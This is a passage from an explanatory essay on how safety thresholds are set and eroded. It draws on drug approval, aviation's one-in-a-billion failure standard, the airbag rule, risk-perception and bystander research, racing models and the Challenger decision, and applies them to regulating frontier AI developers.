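The approval process also keeps useful drugs from patients while reviewers decide. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 amendments had cut the flow of new drugs by more than half, without much evidence that the missing drugs would have been useless. His critics reply that the decline began before 1962 and also occurred in other countries. Officials still have an incentive to delay, because they may face a congressional inquiry if they approve a harmful drug, while patients who die waiting for a good one often never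 learn that it existed.

### Drug-style approval for AI

In October 2026, Shibu's *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026) reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner known for his early work on neural networks, wanted an FDA-style approval system for AI. In 凤凰网's Chinese report on the proposal, *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), Hinton said that a company has to convince the FDA before it can sell a new drug, at a cost of around a billion dollars, and that AI companies should have to meet at least that standard.

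*Certified Safe* (2024) works out how such a system might operate, borrowing mostly from aviation and partly from medicines:

1. A developer that plans to train a model above a compute threshold applies for permission first, and shows how it will keep the model from being stolen.
2. During training, the developer and the regulator agree on a list of safety requirements and an experiment to test each one.
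3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator states how the developer may release it, then monitors it and can order a recall.

One argument for requiring approval is that it gives a company a reason to share what it knows about its models. Another is that competition pushes developers to release early, while most of the people they might harm have no say. There would also be few applicants, because few companies can afford to train a frontier model. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, adds that drug companies must run their trials under a government framework, whereas AI companies largely decide for themselves whether their products are safe.

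The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who wrote a history of the FDA's power, is more doubtful. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell argue that simply copying drug approval would work poorly for frontier AI. A pill has a fixed formula, but an AI product is hard to define when its developer keeps updating the model and customers connect it to other software. Drug reviewers look for known kinds of injury, such as liver damage, while nobody can list all the ways an advanced model might cause harm or say how likely each one is. AI can also harm people who never used the product, and a trial comparing users with non-users would miss that harm. Several companies may share the work of training, adapting and running a model, so no single applicant could vouch for the result.

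*Certified Safe* concedes that some of these problems are serious. The regulator would need a complete list of requirements and a reliable experiment for each, and neither exists yet. A developer could use an unapproved model inside the company without anyone noticing. Better algorithms would also quickly weaken the compute threshold. The best model of 2021 had 280 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and by late 2023 a model with 7 billion outperformed it on a widely used test of knowledge.

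Rare harms are also hard to detect in trials. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular injury, the true rate could be as high as one in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. That rate may be acceptable for a drug with large benefits, but it would be far too high for a model with millions of users if a single misuse could kill thousands of people.

In June 2026, Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House staff member, raised a different objection. It described how a federal testing programme that was voluntary on paper had become a licensing system in practice. Nobody, including the officials granting licences, knew what a developer had to do to get one. The author expected the government to refuse every request for general release until it had a standard to apply.

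Approval seems to work when reviewers have a test that a dangerous product will fail. Such a test already existed in 1937, and the 1938 act made it compulsory. Congress did not require controlled trials of effectiveness until 1962, after medical researchers had spent more than a decade developing them. Carpenter and Ezell likewise suggest that regulators first learn from lighter rules and better testing methods. If regulators wait, however, a disaster may come before the tests are ready. A middle course would be to let a regulator block a model only for dangers it can already test for, such as some kinds of cyberattack.

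Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for something close to this in June 2026. He wanted any model that failed mandatory technical tests to be kept off the market or withdrawn, and cited aviation as his example, according to Turan (2026), *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*.

### How aviation arrived at one in a billion

Aviation regulators allow a failure that would probably destroy an airliner only if its expected frequency is no more than about one in a billion flight hours. Engineers write this as 10^-9 per hour. The guidance that European regulators publish with their rule on aircraft systems, known as 25.1309, derives the figure like this:

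1. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes.
2. Failures of the aircraft's systems, such as its flight controls, hydraulics and electrical power, caused about 10% of those accidents, or one per 10 million hours.
3. New designs should do no worse than this, so all system failures together may cause at most one serious accident per 10 million hours.
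4. An aircraft has about 100 possible system failures that could be catastrophic. Dividing the total equally among them allows each one a rate of one per billion hours.

In one line:

10^-6 × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour

The first two numbers are heavily rounded figures from accident records. The third step is a judgment about what the public would accept, and it assumes the existing level of safety was good enough to be a minimum. The number 100 in the last step was a guess, and the guidance calls it arbitrary. If an aircraft had 1,000 possible failures of this kind, each exactly at the limit, they would cause one accident per million hours, the same as the earlier rate from all causes combined.

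The regulators divided the total because, with only an overall limit, nobody could tell whether a design met it until engineers had analysed every system on the aircraft. With a limit for each failure, the team designing the rudder controls could check its own work without waiting for the team designing the electrical supply.

British officials developed much of this approach in the 1960s, when they had to decide whether to trust automatic landing. Their Air Registration Board wanted the new equipment to cause no more than one fatal accident in 10 million landings, about ten times better than the existing record. A British European Airways Trident made the first automatic landing with paying passengers in 1965. British and French authorities then applied similar reasoning to Concorde. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required in 1970 that catastrophic failures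 be "extremely improbable", and explained in 1982 guidance that this meant about one in a billion. Regulators and industry engineers settled the figure without a vote in Parliament or Congress.

The limit applies to each hour of flying, so it does not cap the total number of accidents. If the world's airliners flew 50 million hours a year and their systems only just met the overall limit, system failures would cause five serious accidents a year. If traffic doubled, the number of accidents would double too, even though every aircraft still met the limit.

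### Why engineers could use the figure

Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, which would take a single aircraft about 114,000 years. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of individual parts, which they can measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aircraft has three separate hydraulic systems and each fails once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three in a one-hour flight is:

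10^-4 × 10^-4 × 10^-4 = 10^-12

That is a thousand times lower than the limit. But suppose one hydraulic failure in a thousand has a cause that disables all three systems at once. The chance of losing all three is then at least 10^-4 × 10^-3, or 10^-7, which is a hundred times higher than the limit. In 1989 an engine broke apart on a DC-10 over Iowa, and the fragments cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems. The crash killed 112 people. Engineers had considered losing all three systems too unlikely to plan for.

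The method therefore depends on good records of how parts fail and how failures occur together. Airlines record the faults their mechanics find, and manufacturers collect those records from many airlines. The Chicago Convention of 1944 requires member countries to investigate serious accidents to foreign aircraft on their territory, and investigators publish their findings so that other airlines can fix the same fault. In 1976 the United States added a confidential system for pilots to report mistakes and near misses. NASA runs it, so pilots do not have to admit mistakes to the regulator that could take away their licences.

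Software doesn't wear out like a pump, so it has no comparable failure rate. Regulators instead check how the manufacturer developed and tested it, most strictly when its failure could destroy the aircraft. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) states that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software that met DO-178, the main standard for this process. But software can also contribute to a crash while doing exactly what its designers specified, as it did on the Boeing 737 MAX.

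Levy and Perl want AI regulators to copy aviation by stating an acceptable failure rate and testing models against it. Their method feeds a model many slightly altered inputs and estimates how often it makes a mistake. This could suit a car's automatic brakes, which they use as their example. It suits deliberate misuse much less well, because a criminal searches for the one input that works, and they say their method does not cover attackers. Without an accident record like aviation's, AI regulators would also have no evidence to support a number as precise as the billion-hour figure.

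*Certified Safe* praises the results of the FAA's process, counting only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. That count predates the January 2025 collision between an airliner and an Army helicopter near Washington, which killed 67 people. Certification of aircraft systems was meant to address only about a tenth of such accidents, by the regulators' figures.

### Ralph Nader and the blame for crashes

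In the mid-1960s, nearly 50,000 Americans died on the roads each year, and most people blamed the drivers. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how the car industry encouraged this view by treating each crash as an isolated event that could be blamed on recklessness, poor policing or bad roads. In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), the lawyer Ralph Nader argued that manufacturers shared the blame because they knew how to build safer cars and chose not to.

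Nader drew on research into the "second collision", in which people inside a crashing car hit the steering column, dashboard or windscreen. Even when a driver's mistake causes the crash, the manufacturer's design largely determines how badly the second collision injures people. If drivers will always make some mistakes, there is more reason to build cars in which people survive them.

General Motors hired private detectives to investigate Ralph Nader, which helped his campaign for car safety. The company's president apologized before a Senate subcommittee in March 1966, and that September President Johnson signed a law that required the government to issue safety standards for new cars.

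Some of Nader's claims held up better than others. His first chapter attacked the handling of the Chevrolet Corvair, but government tests in 1972 found that it handled no worse than other cars of its time, a result he rejected. By then, though, his general point about responsibility had passed into law.

### The rule on automatic crash protection

The first federal standards required seat belts in new cars, but most people did not wear them. In 1969 the Department of Transportation proposed requiring cars to protect people in the front seats without any action on their part. A manufacturer could do this with an airbag or an automatic belt, attached to the door, that closes around the occupant when the door shuts.

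The department used a precise threshold. In a crash into a fixed barrier at 30 miles per hour, instruments in a dummy had to stay below set limits for head injury, chest acceleration and force on the thighs. In 1972 a federal appeals court accepted the principle of automatic protection but told the department to specify the dummy more exactly, so that the test would be objective. After that, people argued less about the injury limits than about whether cars should protect people who did not fasten their belts, and who should pay for it. The answer changed repeatedly:

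| Year | Decision | President |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | The department proposes automatic protection | Nixon |
| 1972 | It requires automatic protection from August 1975 | Nixon |
| 1974 | Congress bans a device that makes people wear belts | Ford |
| 1976 | The department suspends the requirement and plans a trial of airbags | Ford |
| 1977 | It requires automatic protection, starting with large cars in model year 1982 | Carter |
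| 1981 | It repeals the requirement | Reagan |
| 1984 | It brings the requirement back, with a way out | Reagan |

Manufacturers wanted to avoid the cost of airbags and the customer complaints they expected. Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca of the Ford Motor Company argued against the safety rules to President Nixon in April 1971. Ford favoured the ignition interlock, which kept a car from starting until people in the front fastened their belts. The department allowed it as a temporary substitute for automatic protection, but drivers hated it so much that Congress banned it within about a year. General Motors sold roughly 10,000 cars with airbags in the mid-1970s and then stopped.

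Insurers favored airbags, which added to manufacturers' costs but reduced what insurers paid for injuries. They also had technical expertise. William Haddon, a physician and the first head of the government's road safety agency, left in 1969 to run the insurers' research institute and became one of the leading advocates of airbags. Policy at the agency, renamed the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), depended on which president was in office. Joan Claybrook, a former colleague of Nader's, led NHTSA when it reinstated the requirement in 1977. Under President Reagan, the department gave more weight to the troubles of the car industry, which was losing money and jobs.

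### Twelve thousand lives or almost none

In 1977 NHTSA estimated that automatic protection could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. In 1981 it doubted that requiring automatic protection would save many lives, and repealed the requirement. The agency's view changed mainly because it now expected manufacturers to install different equipment, while opinion about how well airbags worked in a crash had changed much less.

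In 1977 NHTSA assumed that 60% of new cars would get airbags and 40% automatic belts. By 1981 manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars. Most of these belts would be easy to detach, and the agency said it could not count on even a five-percentage-point rise in the share of people wearing one. It saw no reason to make the industry spend about $1 billion on equipment that people might unhook.

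A simple formula shows how much the estimate depends on this:

lives saved per year = deaths of unprotected people × share who gain protection × effectiveness

With invented round numbers, suppose that 25,000 people without a belt or airbag die in front seats each year and that either device would save 40% of them:

| What manufacturers install | Share who gain protection | Lives saved per year |
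|---|---|---|
| Airbags in every car | 100% | 10,000 |
| Automatic belts that half of these people leave attached | 50% | 5,000 |
| Automatic belts that nearly everyone detaches | 5% | 500 |

The 40% figure was uncertain. In 1984 the department estimated that an airbag without a belt was 20% to 40% effective. NHTSA later calculated from real crashes that airbags reduced deaths among unbelted drivers by only about 14%. At that rate, airbags in every car would save 3,500 people in this example instead of 10,000, still many more than unworn belts would save.

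### The State Farm ruling and the 1984 compromise

The insurer State Farm and an association of insurers sued over the repeal, while car manufacturers defended it. In June 1983 the Supreme Court ruled for the insurers in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*. Justice Byron White wrote that the car industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag".

All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had overlooked an obvious alternative. If the agency expected people to detach automatic belts, it could have required airbags, and it had not explained why it didn't. Five justices also found that it had dismissed the belts too quickly. In surveys of drivers whose cars had automatic belts, more than twice as many people used them as used ordinary ones. Unlike an ordinary belt, which a person must remember to fasten on every trip, an automatic belt keeps working until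 someone detaches it. The other four thought that the agency had explained itself well enough on this point, and that a new administration could reasonably weigh costs and benefits differently.

The court held that an agency must justify repealing a safety standard with evidence, just as it must when it issues one. It did not order the government to require airbags or say how many lives would justify the cost. A new administration could still change or drop a threshold, but it now had to address the evidence for keeping it.

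In July 1984 Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole announced a compromise that gave insurers a deadline and manufacturers a chance to move responsibility back to drivers. Manufacturers had to fit automatic protection in 10% of the cars they built from September 1986, 25% a year later, 40% the year after that, and all of them from September 1989. But the requirement would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed laws requiring seat belt use by April 1989. Those laws had to meet federal conditions, one of which was that people injured while unbelted could recover less in court.

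Manufacturers then paid for a national campaign for belt laws. Many states passed them, but too many fell short of the federal conditions, so the requirement stayed. Americans ended up with both belt laws and automatic protection, though the 1984 rule had presented them as alternatives. In 1991 Congress went further and required airbags in all new cars by model year 1998. Early airbags inflated forcefully enough to kill some children and small adults, and NHTSA had to change its tests so that manufacturers could make them gentler.

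### Whether standards wait for disasters

The acts of 1938 and 1962 only partly fit the common scholarly view that safety laws follow disasters, though they are among its best examples. Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin, in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), describe this view as a standard story about regulation, in which a dramatic event angers the public and politicians respond with a law.

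The 1938 act was mostly written before the elixir killed anyone. Ballentine writes that Congress had settled most of the disagreements by 1937 and had then stalled. The deaths led Congress to resume work on the bill and add a requirement to prove new drugs safe. The connection between disaster and law was looser in 1962. Senator Estes Kefauver had begun investigating drug prices in 1959, and his bill was in trouble when the news about thalidomide broke. Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the American market using the FDA's existing power over drug safety. Yet the best-known change in the new law was the requirement to prove that drugs work, which reformers had wanted for other reasons.

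Aviation is a poor fit for the pattern of a disaster leading to a standard, because no single crash led to the billion-hour limit. British regulators developed their approach to automatic landing before airlines used it widely, to find out whether it was safe enough to allow. They relied on records of earlier accidents, so the standard arguably followed many disasters, but it came before any disaster with the new equipment.

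No single disaster led to car safety standards either. Cars killed tens of thousands of people a year, usually one or two at a time, and a book followed by a corporate scandal moved Congress to act. Deaths then continued at a similar rate through fifteen years of argument about automatic protection, so the death toll alone does not explain when that standard was set.

The claim also seems stronger than it is because people remember the disasters that led to laws and forget the ones that did not. In 1937 the head of the FDA, Walter Campbell, reminded the public that another new drug, dinitrophenol, had been killing and blinding people for years. Those deaths had not been enough to get the bill through Congress. The elixir killed more than 100 people, many of them children, within about two months, and all the deaths were traced to one product from one company.

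## Why thresholds differ and drift: theories from 1968 to 2026

Congress acted much faster on the elixir than on car crashes, which killed far more people, so the number of deaths alone does not determine how people respond to a danger. In the late 1960s, as governments planned large nuclear programmes, researchers began to study what else people take into account. Others asked why a danger that many people can see may go unreported, why companies copy some safeguards and not others, and how an organization comes to accept a risk it once ruled out.

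### How much risk people accept

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to infer how much risk people would accept from how much they already tolerated. According to Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, his main assumption was that society had found a nearly ideal balance of risk and benefit by trial and error. If so, accident statistics would show how much risk people accept without anyone having to ask them.

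Starr estimated the risk of death and the financial benefit of several common activities and plotted one against the other. He put activities that people choose, such as skiing, on one curve and those he considered involuntary on another. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, quote the three patterns he found:

- People accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones.
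- The risk they accept rises with the cube of the benefit, so twice the benefit justifies eight times the risk.
- They seem to use the risk of dying from disease as a yardstick for other risks.

Starr attached caveats to these patterns, but other writers often quoted them as if they were laws of behaviour. Otway and Cohen therefore fitted new curves to his own data:

| Data | Power of the benefit in Starr's rule | Power in the new fit | Risk accepted for twice the benefit, in the new fit |
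|---|---|---|---|
| Miners' wages | 3 | about 1 | 2 times |
| Voluntary activities | 3 | 1.8 | 3.5 times |
| Involuntary activities | 3 | about 6 | 64 times |

For the miners, Otway and Cohen first subtracted the $2 an hour that a miner would earn for the work itself, since only the rest could be payment for danger. Starr's involuntary curve had four points, and he had placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily because it had no benefit. Without it, only cars, airliners and electric power remained. The new curves for voluntary and involuntary risk crossed, so the gap between them depended on the level of benefit, and they called any fixed ratio speculative.

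The benefits were uncertain too. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year, while Otway and Cohen got about $100 using another reasonable method. Under Starr's cube rule, that tenfold difference changes the acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000, as large as the gap he reported between voluntary and involuntary risks.

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff and four colleagues asked people directly. Their 76 participants, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands, judged 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Some scored the risks and others the benefits. Everyone then said whether each risk was acceptable as it stood and, if not, how many times safer or riskier it could be. The researchers calculated an acceptable level like this:

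acceptable risk = perceived risk ÷ how many times safer it should be

*What makes risk acceptable* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the study with 75 Americans. Cars, for example, scored 50 for risk, and participants thought they should be 7.9 times safer, so the acceptable score was 50 ÷ 7.9, or 6.3.

In the 1978 study by Fischhoff's group, half of all judgements were that an activity should be safer, which counts against Starr's assumption that society had already found the right balance. The group found some support for his idea that people accept more risk for more benefit, but the correlation was weak, at 0.42 among those who had scored risks and 0.31 among those who had scored benefits. Besides whether a risk was chosen, people judged it by how much they dreaded it, which was associated with deaths in large numbers, and by how new and poorly understood it was.

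Fox-Glassman and Weber found that people still ranked the 30 risks in much the same order, and that dread and uncertainty still explained their ratings. But participants now said an activity should be safer in only 26% of their judgements, and the link between benefit and acceptable risk had disappeared. They gave handguns the highest risk score but, on average, wanted almost no reduction in that risk. Surveys of this kind predict fairly well which technologies will frighten people, but it would be hard to calculate a safety threshold from one.

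They also help explain why experts and the public want different thresholds. Slovic and colleagues report that experts' risk ratings closely follow expected deaths per year. Other people can estimate deaths about as well when asked, but their risk ratings also reflect possible catastrophes and harm to future generations. A threshold stated as expected deaths per year leaves those concerns out. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time, yet it damaged the whole American nuclear industry, partly because people took it as a sign of worse to come.

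The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky objected in 1982 that such surveys neglect the social processes that determine which dangers a society fears. The objection seems right, though limited. A questionnaire can measure dread of a technology without showing who spread that dread or who benefits from it.

### Many witnesses, little help

People may agree that something is dangerous and still leave it to others to act. Darley and Latané (1968) tested this in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* with students who sat in separate rooms and talked about college life over an intercom. One of the other voices, a recording, mentioned being prone to seizures and later seemed to have one. Participants could not then speak to the others or find out what they were doing. The experimenters timed how long each participant took to leave the room and get help.

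| Other people the participant thought were listening | Reported before the victim's voice cut off | Average time to report | Calculated chance that at least one person in such a group would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| Four | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column follows from a formula that the psychologists give in a footnote, where P is the chance that each person helps and n is the number of people:

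chance that at least one helps = 1 − (1 − P)^n

With five listeners, the chance that at least one helps by the end of the seizure is 1 − 0.69^5, or 84%. Each person in the larger group was much less likely to help than a single listener, but by then their number made up for it. The larger group mainly delayed help. After 45 seconds, a single listener had a 50% chance of having helped, while a group of five had almost none.

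Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought they were still deciding whether to help, rather than indifferent. Each student bore only part of the responsibility and could expect only part of the blame, and each could suppose that somebody else had already gone for help.

The pair published another experiment that year in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it, compared with 10% of those who sat with two accomplices of the experimenters who ignored the smoke. The pair also tested eight groups of three real participants, and somebody reported the smoke in only three of the groups. The formula gives each group a 98% chance of a report if its members behave as they would alone. The students could see one another this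 time, and each seems to have taken the others' calm as evidence that the smoke was harmless.

Later evidence from outside the laboratory is more encouraging. Skeptoid, a podcast that examines popular beliefs, describes a study of video recordings of public conflicts in three places. At least one bystander intervened in about 90% of them, and intervention was most likely when the most people were present. The 1968 result could still hold, because a crowd can be more likely to produce one helper even if each member is less likely to help. But the recordings do show that bystanders respond differently to open violence than to a voice on an intercom. A 2011 review of bystander research by Peter Fischer and colleagues likewise found that other people's presence discouraged helping less when an emergency was clearly dangerous.

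Some of this probably applies to companies. If responsibility for harm is shared among a model's developer, an app maker and a customer with poor security, each has less reason to pay to prevent it. Each may also assume that another has done the checking. The smoke experiment resembles a market in which every developer sees that no rival is holding back and concludes that it needn't either. Fear of embarrassment in front of strangers and the confusion of a two-minute emergency apply less well, because a company has months to decide and can give a named employee the job. The students also had no part in causing the seizure, whereas a developer built the model.

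### The problem of many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a similar difficulty in government, which he called "the problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for the result. He rejected always blaming the person at the top, who may have known little about the decision. He also rejected blaming the organization, because then no individual has to answer for anything. Thompson instead asked whether each official's acts or omissions helped to cause the outcome, and whether ignorance or compulsion excused them. He did not think officials were excused merely because somebody else would have done the same thing.

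His test is harder to apply when several precautions fail. Suppose a developer could have blocked a criminal's requests and the app maker could have checked who its users were. If either precaution alone would have stopped the attack, each company's omission made a difference. If it would have taken both, neither company's precaution would have changed anything, given the other's omission. Both companies still contributed, but the test does not determine how to divide the cost between them.

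The main criticism of Thompson's approach is that the result can be terrible even when every individual has a fair excuse. In later work he put more weight on making particular people responsible for oversight in advance. The head of one organization can assign this responsibility with an instruction, but separate companies need a contract or a law. Where they have neither, responsibility stays unclear, as it did after the boiler explosion at the Grover shoe factory.

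### Why nearly identical groups behave differently

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter asked why one crowd riots and a similar crowd does not. He gave each person a number, the number of others who had to be rioting before that person would join. He called this a threshold, but "joining number" is clearer here because it measures other people's behaviour rather than danger.

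In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, the joining numbers run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with 0 starts to riot alone, which brings in the person with 1. Those two bring in the person with 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with 1 had a 2 instead, the person with 0 would still riot, but nobody would join. An observer might conclude that the first crowd was violent and the second peaceful, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

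The same reasoning works for ten developers deciding whether to adopt a costly safeguard, such as an outside test before every release. Each will adopt it once enough rivals have:

| Joining numbers | Developers that adopt |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| The same as above, but the law compels any one of the reluctant nine | 10 |

In the last case, the compelled developer brings the total to two, which is enough to restart the process. A little regulation could therefore have a large effect if the numbers are spread like this. The process can also run in reverse. If each developer would drop a safeguard once enough rivals had dropped theirs, one defection could spread through the industry.

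Granovetter showed that the spread of opinion can matter as much as the average. In one calculation, each of 100 people would join a riot once a certain number of others had joined, and those numbers followed a bell curve with an average of 25. With a standard deviation just below about 12, only around six people ended up rioting, but with one slightly above that, nearly everyone did.

The model is hard to test because nobody can observe joining numbers directly. If all ten developers adopt a safeguard, a researcher can always invent joining numbers that would have produced that result. But the developers might instead have adopted it independently because they all faced the same demands from customers or governments. To tell the difference, the researcher would need to know in what order they acted and why. Companies also pay more attention to some rivals than to others, and they can change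 their minds, as Granovetter recognized people do.

### When the most optimistic developer decides

Imitation is not the only reason a group may fail to hold back. Suppose that a model is too dangerous to release, and five developers each have a version of it. Each judges the danger carefully but has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the model is safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases it is:

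1 − 0.9^5 = 0.41, or 41%

With ten developers it is 65%. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the *unilateralist's curse* in a 2016 article. It can arise whenever any one member of a group can act for everyone, even if all the members mean well. One of their examples is a team of scientists who have accidentally created a dangerous virus and must decide whether to publish their work. The member who most overestimates the benefits of acting will act, so the outcome depends on the worst judgement in the group.

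The calculation depends heavily on whether the developers make their mistakes independently. In the middle row of this table, all five rely on the same evidence half the time and reach the same conclusion, right or wrong, and each judges alone the other half.

| How the five judgements are related | At least one wrongly approves | A majority wrongly approves | All five wrongly approve |
|---|---|---|---|
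| Independent | 41% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| Shared half the time | 25% | 5% | 5% |
| Always the same | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Shared judgement makes it less likely that one developer will release a system by mistake while the others hold back, but more likely that all of them will be wrong together. Five independent developers who agreed to follow the majority would cut the risk of a mistaken release from 41% to under 1%, while five who all relied on the same flawed test would gain nothing by voting. Developers use many of the same tests and methods, so their judgements are probably related, though nobody has measured how closely.

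Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that each member of such a group give weight to what the others would decide, by talking to them, voting or deferring to them. But this can also stop a good decision. If a model is safe and useful, having five developers who could release it helps, because the public can still get it if four are too cautious. The curse applies only when acting is a mistake. Anthropic's and OpenAI's opposite decisions in April 2026 are not evidence for it, because nobody has shown that either was wrong.

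### Racing to be first

The unilateralist's curse does not require competition. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman added it in *Racing to the Precipice*, which models several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. They made these assumptions:

1. Each team has some level of ability and chooses how careful to be, from 0 to 1.
2. Care slows a team down. The team with the highest value of ability minus care finishes first, and only that team's AI matters.
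3. The winner's level of care is the probability that its AI is safe. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is equally bad for every team.
4. A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 minus its *enmity*, so a team with an enmity of 1 would find a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

With two teams that know each other's abilities, the leader can be only so careful before the other team would do better to cut corners and overtake it. That limit is:

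greatest care the leader can afford = lead in ability ÷ enmity

Suppose the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose a care level of 0.8, the second team could win by choosing slightly less than 0.5, which would be worth about 0.5 to it. Letting the leader win would be worth 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, so the second team would overtake. At a care level of 0.6, both options are worth 0.3, and the second team gains nothing by overtaking. The leader can then win with a 40% chance of disaster. If enmity were 1, that chance would be at least 70%. If it were 0.3, the leader could be fully careful.

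The model therefore predicts more danger when rivals are closely matched and when they more strongly dislike one another's success. Adding teams can also increase the danger. Information increases it too, which is less expected. Teams are safest when they know nobody's ability, including their own, and least safe when they know everyone's. Two teams that know they are almost level will each cut nearly all their precautions, whereas a team that does not know its position cannot tell whether cutting them would help.

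The model covers only information about ability and does not allow for agreements. This weakens the case it appears to provide against publishing test scores, which frontier developers do with nearly every release. A developer that could also check how careful its rivals were being might agree to slow down if they did too.

The model's other assumptions are also extreme. It has one winner and one decision, and more care always means slower development. Customers never leave a careless company, courts never hold it liable, and the only harm is total disaster. In real markets, several companies have sold competing AI models for years, and some safety work makes a product more useful. The model can't supply a realistic probability of disaster and is best read as showing how competition could lower private thresholds even among developers who all want to avoid one.

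### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

In all of these models, people know how careful they are being. *The Challenger Launch Decision*, sociologist Diane Vaughan's 1996 book on the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, describes an organization that became less careful without noticing. She called this the normalisation of deviance.

Rubber rings, known as O-rings, sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. The designers had intended that hot gas would never damage them. After the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. Vaughan traced how engineers and managers dealt with this and later damage:

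1. They found damage that the design did not allow for.
2. They investigated it, found a plausible cause, and calculated or tested how much more damage the seal could survive.
3. They recorded the damage as an acceptable risk, and the shuttle flew again.
4. When the next flight returned safely with similar damage, they treated it as expected.
5. When worse damage appeared, they repeated the process from a new starting point.

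Each step looked like responsible engineering. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, objected to the reasoning in one of them. A ring had burned a third of the way through, and officials called this a safety factor of three. A boiler with a safety factor of three would show no damage at its working pressure. The erosion meant the seal was not working as designed, so nobody had a sound basis for calculating a margin.

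The safe flights were also weaker evidence than they seemed. *Challenger* was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th launch. After 24 flights without a loss, the true chance of losing a shuttle could still have been as high as 12% per flight, at the 95% confidence level. Feynman reported that some NASA managers put the chance at one in 100,000.

The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the booster manufacturer, advised against it because the forecast was below freezing and cold might stiffen the rings. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers then withdrew the advice. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a reversal of the burden of proof, because engineers who had once had to show that a flight was safe now had to show that it was unsafe. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off,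 and all seven astronauts died.

The engineers were right about the cold, but they had compared only flights with damaged rings. Those flights had taken place in both warm and cool weather, so temperature seemed to make little difference. The commission later added the flights without damage. All four flights with joints at 63°F or below had damaged rings, compared with three of the 20 warmer flights.

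Vaughan concluded that the managers had followed NASA's procedures and believed the launch was safe, rather than knowingly gambling with the astronauts' lives. This is arguably too kind to them, since the engineers who knew the seals best had told them plainly not to launch. But her account explains why the same engineers had accepted eroded seals for years, which a story of reckless managers does not. It also gained support in 2003, when the shuttle *Columbia* broke apart after foam struck its wing. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem.

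### From Boeing to AI developers

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers are open to the same process. They take four mechanisms from research on organizations and match each to past disasters and to AI:

| Mechanism | In a past disaster | In AI, according to Barkett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to produce | *Challenger*: a slipping launch schedule | Rivalry among developers, and between the United States and China |
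| False assurance from past success | *Challenger*: each safe return made the next launch easier to approve | Developers treat a release without an incident as proof that their tests work |
| Information that does not reach decision-makers | Three Mile Island: operators handled faults informally and did not report them | Safety staff may find problems without having the power to stop a release |
| Weakening of independent oversight | Boeing 737 MAX: Boeing employees did much of the regulator's checking | Developers write, test and enforce their own safety frameworks |

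The 737 MAX is their clearest example of weak oversight. Boeing wanted to compete quickly with a new Airbus, so it put larger engines on an existing aircraft instead of designing a new one. The engines changed how the aircraft handled, and Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. During development, engineers gave MCAS more power and let it rely on a single sensor, and someone judged each change acceptable. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after faulty readings led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The crashes killed 346 people. A congressional investigation found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers' concerns about the certification.

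A company can weaken a safety threshold without changing the number, by changing what it applies to. Aviation's billion-hour limit for catastrophic failures stayed the same, but Boeing put mistaken MCAS activation in a less serious category, with a looser limit, because it assumed that pilots would react correctly within seconds. A frontier developer could do the same by deciding that a worrying test result does not count as the capability its threshold describes.

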